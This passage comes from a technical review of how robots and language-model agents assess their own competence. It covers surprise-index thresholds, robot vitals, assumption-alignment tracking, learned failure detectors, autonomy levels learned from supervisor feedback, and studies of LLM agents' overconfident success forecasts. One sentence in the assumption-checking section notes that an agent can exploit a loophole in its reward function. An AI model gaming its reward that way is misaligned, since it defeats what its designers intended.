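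The surprise index doesn't show whether a robot is doing better or worse than predicted, since being ahead of schedule can be just as surprising as being behind. The robot needs new rollouts to tell which it is, and these can only do that if it has found out what changed. Suppose the truck slows down in mud that its sensors can't detect. The new rollouts would start from the right place but assume the old speed, so the new score would still be too optimistic and the truck would soon set off another alarm. The paper's experiments on the full algorithm avoided this problem because the simulated robot had a sensor that recognised every obstacle, and the real robot's camera read printed tags that the researchers had stuck on the obstacles.

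The paper first tested the model quality assessment alone, with 20 runs in each of three conditions. In the first, the simulated robot crossed a patch of ground that halved its speed and added random noise to its movements, and the world model included the patch. In the second, the patch was the same but the world model left it out. The third was the wall test described earlier. A real wheeled robot then repeated the three conditions over about 4 m of laboratory floor, with sandbags for the rough patch and a cardboard box for the wall. The averages over whole runs were:

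| Condition | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground, included in the world model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground, missing from the world model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Blocked path, missing from the world model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The comparison between the first two rows is the most informative because the ground was equally bad in both, so the drop came from the error in the model and not from the difficulty of the task. The gaps were smaller on the real robot, but the order was the same and all the differences were statistically significant. These are averages over time, so they don't show how soon the number fell after the trouble began, or how often a given threshold would have caused an alarm.

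Another drawback of monitoring position is that the robot has to be in some trouble before its position looks wrong. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, avoided this in an earlier version of the algorithm by monitoring the numbers of craters and dust zones within the agent's view, so that it could reassess before driving into any of them. The agent delivered supplies in a simulated disaster area, choosing whichever of three delivery points had the highest outcome score. In half of the tests, the obstacles moved after ten steps without the agent's knowledge. When they moved, the agent that reassessed after surprises made significantly more deliveries over 100 attempts per condition than one that assessed its chances only at the start. When they stayed put, the two did equally well. In a separate test, the agent's confidence fell when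 obstacles appeared and rose when they vanished, so the algorithm can also detect that a task has become easier.

### Choosing the threshold

A high threshold causes frequent reassessment, which keeps the score up to date but uses a lot of computing. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* measured this trade-off with seven thresholds from 0 to 1. The simulated robot crossed a rough patch and then met a wall, neither of which was in its initial world model. At a threshold of 0 the robot never reassessed, and at 1 it reassessed at almost every check. The threshold had a correlation of −0.75 with the error in the reported score and 0.86 with the share of task time spent on assessment.

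"Error" here means the difference from the score the robot would have reported if it had rerun its rollouts at every step. It doesn't measure whether the robot reached its goal in time. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure approximates constant reassessment with less computation, but any fault in the simulator would affect both. The correlations also don't show which threshold is best. The paper describes a value close to zero as a good compromise and uses 0.05 in a demonstration with a human supervisor, but adds that the right value depends on the mission. A Mars rover might need a higher threshold, to catch problems early, than a food delivery robot in San Francisco, where needless reassessments would delay deliveries.

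A threshold of 0.05 sounds strict, but the robot applies it to three coordinates every second. If the model is exactly right, each index is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so each has a 5 percent chance of falling below 0.05. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. Over 60 checks there are 180 chances for a false alarm:

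| Threshold | Deviation that triggers it | False alarm at one check | At least one in 60 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.0 standard deviations | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 3% | 84% |
| 0.001 | 3.3 | 0.3% | 16% |
| 0.0003 | 3.6 | 0.09% | 5% |

At a threshold of 0.05, a robot with a perfect model would average eight or nine false alarms per minute of driving. At 46 seconds each, they would take more than six minutes of computing. The real figures would be somewhat lower because successive errors are related. A robot that is late at one check will probably be late at the next, so false alarms tend to come in clusters.

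Yet the paper describes nothing like this in its demonstration, which the researchers ran ten times with a threshold of 0.05. After a box appeared in its way, the robot reassessed and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor, the paper's first author, steered it around the box and handed back control. The robot then reassessed, reported "very good confidence" and drove to its goal.

The average of 0.88 in the first experiment may explain why there were so few alarms. With an exactly calibrated model and three independent coordinates, the lowest of the three indices should average 0.25. The much higher average means that the robot was nearly always much closer to its predicted position than the model's predicted spread implied, so that spread was probably far too wide. This is an inference from the averages, not a finding of the paper, but work by Ratheesh and colleagues supports it.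 They simulated a spacecraft with a sensor whose true noise was sometimes smaller and sometimes larger than the level assumed in the model. With the correct noise level, the index averaged 0.5, as a single index should. When the true noise was half or three-quarters of the assumed level, the index, computed over all measurements so far, quickly rose to 1.

The excess spread may have been deliberate. In the experiment with seven thresholds, the researchers set the minimum predicted spread to 1 m so that an overconfident model would not predict a single exact position. Some minimum is necessary because a robot on a flat floor barely varies in height, and a tiny measurement error would otherwise give an index near 0. With a standard deviation of 1 m, an index of 0.88 corresponds to an error of about 15 cm, which is plausible for a small robot with accurate positioning. But the paper mentions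 the minimum only for the threshold experiment, so it may not have applied to the runs that averaged 0.88.

If it did apply, it would explain the lack of false alarms but also make the test slow. With a standard deviation of 1 m, the robot has to be about 2 m from its predicted position before the index drops below 0.05, and the arena was only 4 m wide.

Vague predictions can also produce a high index, which the paper treats as a sign of a good model. A model that predicted the robot would be "somewhere within a kilometre" would score close to 1 at every check. A designer who always sees values near 1 should suspect that the predictions are too vague to be useful.

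A designer can set the threshold from records of normal runs, as in conformal prediction, without trusting the model's spread. Suppose the designer has 99 runs in which nothing went wrong and notes the lowest index in each. The fifth-smallest of these 99 numbers becomes the threshold. If the next run is also normal and exchangeable with the others, the chance that its lowest index falls below the threshold is 5 percent. This is the false alarm rate for the whole run, so it already accounts for repeated checks, related errors and a spread that is too wide. However, the method doesn't make a vague model better at detecting real trouble.

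Another option is to compute a single index for all measurements since the start, as Ratheesh and colleagues do. Suppose a robot is 1.5 standard deviations from its predicted position at each of 60 checks. Each separate index is 0.13, so none falls below a threshold of 0.05. But if the errors are expected to be independent, ε = 60 × 1.5² = 135 with 60 degrees of freedom, and the combined index is well below one in a million.

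Ratheesh and colleagues tried this on a learned policy that keeps a simulated spacecraft in an unstable orbit. The index averaged about 0.5 while the spacecraft followed the expected path, and dropped when the spacecraft began to diverge. The drop came earlier when they made the starting position more uncertain than it had been in training. The method needs the correct correlations between measurements at different times, and inverting the matrix that holds them takes more computation as the task goes on. Combining variables can also make a fault harder to detect. If one coordinate is off by two standard deviations and the other two are exactly as predicted, the combined index is 0.26, whereas the lowest single index is 0.05.

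### Robot vitals

All the tests so far need a world model that predicts the robot's state from second to second. A designer without one can still monitor signs of trouble directly. Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022), in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, borrow the idea from hospitals, where nurses check pulse and temperature to decide which patients need attention first. They use five "vitals" for a wheeled robot:

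- how fast it is approaching its goal
- how much it jolts
- its speed
- the noise in its laser scanner
- how fast two separate estimates of its position are drifting apart, which happens when the wheels spin but the robot is stuck

Ramesh and colleagues convert each vital into a probability that the robot is "suffering", using a formula tuned in preliminary experiments. They combine these probabilities into one, p, and add up p × log p over time to get a score they call robot health.

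They tested the score with rough ground and laser noise in simulation, and with obstacles, a high-friction mat and laser noise on a real robot. The rank correlation between average health and the time taken to finish was −0.93 in simulation and −0.77 on the real robot, so robots in poorer health tended to take longer. But p × log p is lowest when p is about 0.37 and zero both when p is 0 and when p is 1, so the formula, taken literally, gives a robot that is certainly suffering the same health as one with no problems. The strong correlations suggest that p rarely got that high in the trials, but p itself would be a safer score.

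These correlations also compare two quantities that are known only at the end of a run. They show that health reflects how badly a run is going. This is useful to a supervisor deciding which of several robots to help, but the correlations don't show how likely a robot is to finish on time. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* makes this criticism of robot vitals and extends it to methods that monitor a robot's design assumptions. The criticism is too harsh on those methods, because assumption-alignment tracking does produce a forecast.

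### Assumption-alignment tracking

Every program that controls a robot works only under certain conditions, which its designers usually know at least in part. Cao, Gautam and colleagues, in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, turn these conditions into tests that run throughout the task. One of their examples is a simulated robot that has to drive to its charger, guided by a camera overhead. The method has five steps:

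1. List the assumptions behind each program. The mapping program assumes that the camera has little noise and that only the charger is red. The planner assumes that nothing but the robot moves. The controller assumes that the robot drives straight when told to.
2. Write a small program, called an alignment checker, to test each assumption.
3. Add a few progress checkers, which measure how the task is going overall, for example by the robot's average speed or the share of the distance it has covered.
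4. Collect past runs, including some in which assumptions failed. At each moment, record the checkers' results and the ratio between the time the robot still needed and the time its planner expected.
5. In a new run, find the past moments with the most similar results, and use their ratios to correct the planner's present estimate.

Suppose the robot has been driving for 60 seconds, its planner expects another 100, and the deadline is 220 seconds. The three most similar past moments have ratios of 1.1, 1.5 and 2.5, weighted by similarity at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The predicted finishing times are therefore 170, 210 and 310 seconds. The first two meet the deadline, so the estimated probability of success is 0.5 + 0.3 = 80 percent. The checkers are tests, but the method uses past experience to turn their results into a forecast, so it is also partly learning-based.

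Cao and colleagues first checked whether violated assumptions were related to performance. They ran the charger task 41 times in each of four mazes while interfering with the camera and the wheels. In every maze, violations per unit of time correlated with completion time at between 0.78 and 0.89. They then tested the forecasts in two of the mazes, using past runs from the other two. They also tested the forecasts with a robot in a grid world whose assumptions about the world were partly false, and with a real robot arm that had five minutes to arrange nine blocks on a table.

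In all three tasks, the forecasts separated successes from failures well by halfway through the allowed time. They did this much earlier for the charger robot and the arm, because an overhead camera showed the whole scene from the start. The robot in the grid world could sense only its immediate surroundings, so it had to move around before it could detect that an assumption was false.

Alignment checkers were most useful early in a task, when there was little progress to measure. They also responded faster to sudden changes than measures of progress did. When Cao and colleagues added camera noise after 60 seconds of a normal run, the forecast based on alignment checkers dropped at once. The forecast based on progress took much longer to fall because the robot had done well in the first minute.

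### Can designers list every assumption?

Israelsen and colleagues doubt that checking assumptions can work for complicated systems. An agent can depend on an enormous number of assumptions, and checking them all could take more computing than the agent's own decisions. Designers can't know in advance which ones will matter. A violated assumption may not cause failure, since the truck could still succeed by luck if the gang's motorcycles break down. An agent can also do something its designers never wanted by exploiting a loophole in its reward function, without violating any assumption on the list.

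Cao and colleagues' method handles harmless violations well because it predicts the outcome from what happened after similar violations in the past, rather than treating every violation as a failure. In one run with the robot arm, the lighting changed slightly after 20 seconds and two checkers reported violations. The forecast still favoured success because the past runs included similar cases, and the arm finished in just under a minute.

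A forecast based on past runs fails when those runs contain nothing similar to the current situation. In another test, Cao and colleagues damaged the charger robot's wheels so badly that it drove in circles, which was worse than anything in its records. The checkers detected the violations, but the forecast stayed optimistic for a long time. Event-triggered assessment doesn't depend on such records. If its simulator included the damage, the rollouts would show the robot circling even if no robot had done so before.

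Cao and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be unable to list every assumption, and they rely on progress checkers to cover those left out. They tested this by having a person move each block away whenever the robot arm reached for it. The checker meant to detect moving objects didn't work properly, so the forecast based on alignment checkers kept predicting success. The forecasts that included progress reflected the problem within 30 to 40 seconds. After a minute the person stopped, and the arm completed the task in time. The forecast based only on progress was slower to recover than the one that used both kinds of checker.

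Self-assessment can require a lot of extra programming. For the charger robot, it took more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the programs that drove the robot. But designers may not need all of it. Violations of assumptions tend to occur together, because a noisy camera also produces a poor map and a wandering path. Cao and colleagues found that the sensor checkers alone gave good forecasts for relatively little effort. They also suggest that widely used robotics software could come with ready-made checkers for its assumptions.

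If an assumption that nobody thought of fails, a progress checker can detect the failure, but only after the robot's performance has suffered. That is soon enough for an arm that is handling blocks more slowly than expected, but not for a rover that could fall into a crater before the checker detects a problem.

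## Learning from experience where the system succeeds and fails

Records of past runs can show where a system fails even if nobody knows why. If the truck has lost its load on one wet night in five, the dispatcher has good reason not to send it out on the next wet night, whether the cause is the tyres, the roadside sensors or the gang's habits. Designers don't have to list the cause in advance or include it in a simulator.

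A learning-based assessment takes five steps:

1. Collect runs and label each one. The label can be the outcome, compared with the standard, or feedback from a person, such as a driver taking the wheel.
2. Choose features that describe the situation. The system must know them at the moment of prediction, so tonight's weather forecast is usable before departure but the number of emergency stops isn't.
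3. Fit a predictor of success to some of the runs, and test it on the rest.
4. Set a threshold for acting on the prediction.
5. Keep recording, and refit the predictor when the system or its surroundings change.

Suppose the truck has failed on 13 of 300 deliveries, or 4.3 percent, which meets a standard of at most one loss in twenty. But 8 of the failures happened in the 40 runs on wet nights, a rate of 20 percent, and 5 in the other 260 runs, a rate of 2 percent. These two rates already form a simple predictor of failure. If a lost load costs ten times as much as cancelling a run that would have succeeded, cancelling is cheaper whenever the probability of failure is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. The truck's runs should therefore be cancelled on wet nights. Forty runs give only a rough estimate of the wet-night failure rate, but even the low end of the 95 percent confidence interval,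 about 11 percent, is above the threshold.

Once the dispatcher follows this rule, the truck collects no more data on wet nights. If new tyres solve the problem, the records will never show it. So the dispatcher has to let some doubtful runs go ahead, with a person supervising.

### Borrowing the verdict of the nearest known case

A robot can start with no records if it can recognise familiar places and ask a person about unfamiliar ones. *Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020) presents such a method for a robot that uses a camera to search a building for people.

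A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, so that similar-looking places get similar vectors. The robot measures the distance d between the current vector and the closest one in its memory, and converts it into a probability that it knows the place:

P(known) = e^(−d²/S²)

The constant S determines how quickly familiarity fades with distance. Burghouts and colleagues set it using a large public collection of photographs of places, so that the typical distance between a photograph and its nearest neighbour, such as a park and a forest, gives a probability of about 0.5. Half that distance gives 0.84, and twice that distance gives 0.06.

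If P(known) is below a preset threshold, the robot asks a person whether it is competent in its current location and stores the answer. Otherwise, it uses the answer for the nearest stored place. The competence score is P(known) if the person said the robot was competent there and −P(known) if not, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

Burghouts and colleagues tried this on camera recordings from a robot driving through an office building. In the first corridor, the robot had to ask a person whether it could find people there, and the person said it could. It then treated the other corridors as known. It asked again when it entered a laboratory, where desks and chairs hid people from view, and the person said it was not competent there. On a second trip along the same route, it made both judgments without asking. This demonstrates the method but doesn't test it, because the second trip covered places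 already in memory and the paper gives no accuracy figures.

A score of 0.95 means that the place looks very much like one where a person once approved, not that the chance of success is 95 percent. The share of several neighbours that ended in success would give an estimate of that chance, and assumption-alignment tracking does something similar. But more neighbours don't help if the features leave out something that affects success. A network that recognises types of rooms will put two corridors close together even if one has a glass wall that the robot can't see.

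The same idea works for software agents that run on language models. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates an agent's chance of success from its past cases. AUROC measures how well such estimates separate successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in which failed runs often look clean, the agents' own stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.72 across four models, while retrieved experience reached 0.86. The estimates also improved as the store of cases grew. However, the method made them after each run finished, so they can help decide whether to trust a result but not whether to start a task.

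### Learning from approvals and overrides

A robot that works with a supervisor gets feedback all the time, because the supervisor approves some actions, refuses others and sometimes takes over. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, put this feedback inside the robot's planning problem. Their competence-aware system chooses both what to do next and how much autonomy to do it with. The paper's main example has four levels of autonomy:

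| Level | What happens | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | A person performs the action | None |
| 1, verified | The robot asks for permission first | Approval or disapproval |
| 2, supervised | The robot acts while a person watches | Override or no override |
| 3, unsupervised | The robot acts alone | None |

The planner uses three models. A domain model describes how actions change the world and assigns each action a cost. An autonomy model lists the levels of autonomy the robot may currently use for each action in each state. A feedback model, learned from experience, estimates how likely the person is to approve, disapprove or override.

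Suppose a delivery robot reaches a closed door and can either call a person to open it or ask permission to open it itself. We assign invented penalties of 10 for calling a person, 2 for asking permission and 1 for opening the door. If the person refuses permission, the robot has to call them anyway, so asking first has an average penalty of 2 + p × 1 + (1 − p) × 10, where p is the probability of approval. At p = 0.9 this is 3.9, so the robot should ask. At p = 0.2 it is 10.2, so the robot should call the person at once. As the robot learns how this person responds to doors of this kind, it stops asking for permission it is unlikely to get.

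Basich and colleagues define competence as the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, given perfect knowledge of how the person responds. In symbols, the competence for action a in state s is

χ(s, a) = argmin over l of q(s, a, l)

where q is the expected total cost of taking the action at level l and planning optimally afterwards. The state includes the level that the robot used last, since switching levels can have a cost of its own.

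Unlike the definition of competency used so far, this one contains no success rate. It describes the robot and the person together, and Basich and colleagues stress that the system is only as competent as the person believes it to be. A nervous supervisor who overrides a capable truck at every junction makes it less competent in this sense. A careless supervisor who approves everything makes it more competent, and the feedback model can't correct either supervisor's mistakes.

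To discover whether a higher level would be cheaper, the robot has to try it. Trying it at random could be dangerous, so the robot first needs a person's permission to use a level that its autonomy model forbids. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration. They prove that a robot using it will eventually choose the cheapest level for every action in every state, whatever its initial estimates of the feedback, under these conditions:

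- The person responds consistently, and the probabilities of the responses depend only on the current situation and stay the same over time.
- The robot keeps encountering every combination of state and action.
- Its estimates of the person's responses converge.
- From a level that the robot may use at the start, a chain of neighbouring levels leads to the best one, and the person would permit every level in the chain.

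The theorem describes behavior in the limit, so it puts no bound on how long learning takes. Its first condition also rules out a supervisor who is still getting to know the robot. Basich and colleagues reply that such a person's responses will eventually settle, as long as the robot's abilities stay fixed. Monthly software updates would keep restarting that process.

Sensible feedback can also look unreliable. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can open doors by pushing but not by pulling, and its sensors can't tell the two kinds apart. A person who approves only the push doors therefore seems to answer at random. If half of the doors open with a push, the robot learns an approval rate of 50 percent. With the costs above, asking has an average cost of 7.5, so the robot will keep asking at every door indefinitely. It can't do better without a feature that distinguishes the two kinds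 of door.

All the paper's experiments were simulations. In one, a campus delivery robot had to cross roads and pass through doors whose colours meant different things in different buildings. When it repeated a single delivery, the robot asked permission for 46 percent of its actions in the first run. By run 150 it no longer asked, acting alone 87.5 percent of the time and leaving the rest to a person. By then, after about 275 pieces of feedback, it chose the best level of autonomy in almost all the states it could still reach. When the start and destination changed randomly, it needed about 450 runs and 375 pieces of feedback to choose the best level in almost all states across the campus. A simulated car learning to pass an obstacle in its lane chose the best level in almost 90 percent of states after fewer than 60 pieces of feedback.

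These demands on a supervisor are modest, especially since the feedback comes from help the robot needed anyway. But the experiments measure how well the robot learned a simulated person's responses, and real people may be less consistent. The robot also gets no more feedback once it acts unsupervised. The planner then assumes that the robot's actions work as the domain model predicts, so the model would not reveal if the person had given permission too early.

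### Detecting failures from a robot's sensors and policy

Another approach trains a separate program to predict when a particular component will fail. An early example is *Introspective Perception* (Daftry and colleagues, 2016), which trained a model to predict failures in the vision system of small drones that fly outdoors by camera. The model made its predictions directly from the camera images. The vision system can be confident when it is wrong, so the model instead learned which kinds of images had led to failures.

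Most recent work concerns vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the pot on the stove", and output a robot's movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these models succeed in 80 to 90 percent of attempts at familiar tasks but often in only 30 to 60 percent at new ones. Training a separate failure detector for every new task would be impractical, so the paper presents a single detector for many tasks.

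*SAFE* detects failures from the model's internal activations, the numbers its last layer produces before they are converted into movements. In a plot of these activations, failed runs of different tasks fell in the same region. A small network learns to give high scores to activations from failed runs and low scores to those from successful runs. Training requires only a label of success or failure for each run, not the time at which the failure occurred. An alarm goes off when the score leaves a band fitted to successful runs by conformal prediction. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

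The data came from three policies in simulation and from a real robot arm with 13 tasks, each with 30 successful and 30 failed runs. On the real arm and on one of the simulated benchmarks, three tasks stayed out of training to test the detector on something new. Averaged over the simulations, the results were:

| Method | AUROC, tasks in training | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Better SAFE version for each column | 0.82 | 0.78 |
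| Nearest stored successes and failures | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Best measure of how much ten sampled actions differ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Best measure based on the probabilities the policy gives its own output | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The last row covers only two of the four simulated set-ups, because not every policy gives its output probabilities. Those probabilities are a weak predictor of failure. It works better to have the policy generate ten actions and measure how much they differ, and in one set-up this was the best method on new tasks. But generating ten actions made the policies about 1.5 to 2.2 times slower. Looking up the nearest stored cases works about as well as a trained network on familiar tasks, but the network does better on new ones.

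These figures don't show how early the warnings come. *SAFE* compares the alarms with the moments when a person judged that a run had gone wrong, and concludes that the detector can warn early, potentially before the failure. In the paper's real-robot examples, however, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper, which leaves time to stop and try again but not to prevent the slip.

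Elapsed time can also make a detector look better than it is, because a successful run ends when the task is done, whereas a failed run often continues to the time limit. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) calculate that on one set of simulated tasks, a detector that used only elapsed time would catch every failure while flagging about 10 percent of successes. Its warnings would be useless because they would come when the time is nearly up. Jadhav and colleagues therefore count scores only up to the length of the shortest recorded run of each task, which leaves the time-only detector no better than chance.

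### Why rare failures are hard to predict

*SAFE* used real-robot data with as many failures as successes, and excluded the task of picking up a Coke can from one simulated benchmark because the policy succeeded 98 percent of the time. Both choices make sense for comparing detectors, but a robot good enough to deploy will mostly do tasks it rarely fails.

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of successes. If the robot fails on 1 percent of runs, 10,000 runs include 100 failures and 9,900 successes. The detector raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 90 of 585 alarms, or about 15 percent, are right. The same detector looks excellent on balanced data:

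| Failure rate | Correct alarms in 10,000 runs | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

The AUROC would be the same in every row because it compares one failure with one success, regardless of how common each is. Accuracy is an even worse measure. At a 1 percent failure rate, this detector is right on 95 percent of runs, while a program that never raises an alarm is right on 99 percent.

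For half of its alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag no more than about 0.9 percent of successful runs. Even with more false alarms, it can be useful if responding to an alarm takes little effort. A flagged run is 15 times as likely to fail as an average one, and an unflagged run fails about once in 900. That difference could justify a brief check by a supervisor, but stopping the robot at every alarm would interrupt more than five successful runs for each failure caught.

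Rare failures also make the detector harder to build. At a 1 percent failure rate, collecting 30 failures takes about 3,000 runs. Even then, if a detector catches 27 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 74 to 97 percent. At the same failure rate, if the person labelling the runs marks just 1 percent of the successes as failures, about half of the recorded failures are really successes.

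An intervention is also an ambiguous label, because when a driver takes the wheel, nobody learns whether the truck would have failed. A predictor trained to count every takeover as a failure will predict when drivers get nervous, which may be a poor guide to when the truck would fail.

### Learning from successes alone

Since successful runs are plentiful, a detector can learn what they look like and flag anything unusual. Jadhav and colleagues list three recent detectors that need no failed runs: FAIL-Detect, FIPER and VLA-FAIL. Such detectors look for unfamiliar situations, uncertainty or inconsistent plans. Inconsistency can be checked because many robot policies plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and plan again. If two successive plans give different movements for the period they both cover, the policy may be in difficulty.

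A failure detector can learn from successful runs alone without losing much accuracy. Jadhav and colleagues compared a detector trained on both successes and failures with one that measured only how far the policy's activations were from those of successful runs, relative to their usual spread. They tested both in simulations where conditions changed without warning, such as the light dimming or the camera moving. The success-only detector had a higher AUROC on three of five test sets, by 0.015 to 0.107, and a lower one on the other two, by 0.034 and 0.044. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for learning from successes alone on real hardware. Its detector uses the policy's activations to estimate how far the task has progressed, and raises an alarm when progress falls behind that of a normal run. It separated successes from failures better than SAFE, which also learned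 from failed runs.

These detectors mistakenly flag harmless novelty, such as a new tablecloth. *SAFE* argues that this makes them a poor fit for general-purpose robots, which meet new tasks all the time. The paper found that two leading success-only techniques overfitted to their training tasks. But it had adapted both to use failed runs as well, so the comparison doesn't show how the original versions would have performed.

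They also miss failures that look normal. In one of SAFE's examples, a robot fails to grasp an object but still goes through the placing motion. Its movements could be close to those of a successful run, apart from the empty gripper. *Progress Probes P²* suggests that some failures escape its detector because they barely change the policy's activations. A check for inconsistent plans can miss a robot that keeps retrying the same failed grasp, because its plans may be very consistent. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) therefore combines two signals. One detects failures accurately. The other warns earlier but less accurately, and tends to do better on robots stuck in a loop. Only the combination was reliable across tasks.

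Learning from successes also does not solve the base-rate problem. If the designer sets the threshold so that 5 percent of successes cause an alarm, and 1 percent of runs fail, most alarms will still be false. The designer also still needs failed runs to measure how many failures the detector catches.

### When the task or the policy changes

A learned predictor assumes that future runs resemble past ones. Jadhav and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using 434 recorded runs of four vision-language-action models on real robot arms. They trained a detector on ten runs of one task, then switched to another task and a new version of the policy. The detector's average AUROC was 0.62 on the first task and 0.54 after the switch, which is close to guessing. Changing the alarm threshold can't fix this, because it doesn't change how the detector ranks the runs.

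Their remedy keeps most of the detector's network fixed and refits only the last layer after every run. The refit uses all outcomes so far, gives old runs less weight, and adds a penalty for moving far from the original settings. The penalty keeps the detector close to its starting point while it has few new outcomes to learn from. After the switch, the updated detector averaged 0.66, compared with 0.61 for starting again from scratch at the moment of the switch, even though that method was told when the change happened.

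With an AUROC of 0.66, the updated detector gives a failed run a higher score than a successful one about two times in three. That is better than the frozen detector but still weak. The gains were smaller in simulation, between 0.02 and 0.05 on four test sets, with no clear difference on the fifth.

The threshold adjusts separately, and only after successful runs, because an alarm can be false only if the run succeeds. With a target of 10 percent false alarms, the threshold rises by 0.045 after each false alarm and falls by 0.005 after each success without one. These changes balance when one success in ten causes an alarm. After N successes, the overall false alarm rate is guaranteed to be within 21/N of the target, or about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes. The guarantee holds however poor the scores are, so it doesn't ensure that the detector catches any failures. It also requires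 correct labels for every outcome.

### Can language-model agents predict their own success?

An agent built on a language model can state its chance of success before it starts a task. This doesn't require collecting runs or training a detector, but the estimate isn't based on the agent's own past successes and failures unless someone supplies that record.

So far, these forecasts have been somewhat informative but often far from the true rates. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) let agents read the code, but not run or change it, before they forecast whether the same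 underlying model would complete a large software change. The forecasts' AUROC was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. With only 100 tasks, even the best of these results is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Overconfidence is common but not universal. In *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026), three GPT models underestimated their success rates on 93 smaller software repairs. Only two of the six models tested, both versions of Claude, made better forecasts than simply predicting the model's average success rate for every task. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a large model with two small ones on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The large model overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the small ones by 22 to 41.

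The most demanding test is in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling. It settled nine of the 87 suitable conjectures. Some of the average forecasts from these studies are below. For command-line tasks, the forecast is the actual success rate plus the reported gap.

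| Model and tasks | Average forecast | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, large software changes | 99% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, smaller software repairs | 93% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, smaller software repairs | 63% | 81% |
| GLM-5.2, command-line tasks | 86% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, command-line tasks | 80% | 42% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

The models' forecasts vary much less than their results. Gemini's success rate was almost four times as high on the smaller repairs as on the larger ones, but its average forecast for the smaller repairs was slightly lower. GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen model gave similar forecasts for the same tasks, although one succeeded far more often. A user who saw only the forecasts would learn little about which tasks are hard or which model is stronger.

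The gap for the conjectures probably exaggerates the problem. The model chose them because its own forecasts were high, and that kind of selection favors conjectures for which the forecast was too high. The gap might be smaller on conjectures that somebody else had picked. The model was better at ranking the conjectures than at estimating its chances of settling them, with an AUROC of 0.71. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75 percent chance and 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited time would have done well to start at the top of the list. That advantage is uncertain, though, because there were only nine successes.

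Estimates of success made after the agent has started a task aren't necessarily more accurate. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that halfway through long tasks, average confidence was 77 percent, while the actual success rate was 31 percent. Confidence became much more informative only near the end. In experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, agents lost confidence as they worked, but by about the same amount in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed.

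A record of past results makes the forecasts more accurate. When Fradkin and Krishnan told each model its success rate, average confidence and typical errors on the other tasks, the average gap between forecast and result fell from about 11 to 6 percentage points. This mostly corrects the overall level of the forecasts, and the models remained poor at telling which tasks they would do well on. Barkan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they offered models a series of nine contracts, each earning a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half of the contracts, which was the right share, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, not better at spotting the tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit.

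Another option is to train the agent on its outcomes. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small language model at each step with 1 − (c − Y)², where c is its stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the true chance of success. If that chance is 30 percent, for example, stating 0.9 earns 0.43 on average, while stating 0.3 earns 0.79. In a simulated household, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 to below 12 percentage points, and the agent did no worse at its tasks.

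Hathidara also found that the agent had learned to recognise, from its first step, which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An agent needs the first ability to decide whether to begin a task and the second to decide whether to stop partway. For deciding whether to stop, a detector that reads the model's internal activations may work better. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that these activations gave a far more reliable signal than the agent's text, much as SAFE found for robots.

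## Reasoning from expert knowledge about tasks and capabilities

Most of these predictors depend on past attempts, and a truck on its first day has none. But its designers already know which parts it has, what each part can do and what a delivery involves. A knowledge-based method stores these facts in a form that software can reason with, so the truck can assess itself before it has driven anywhere.

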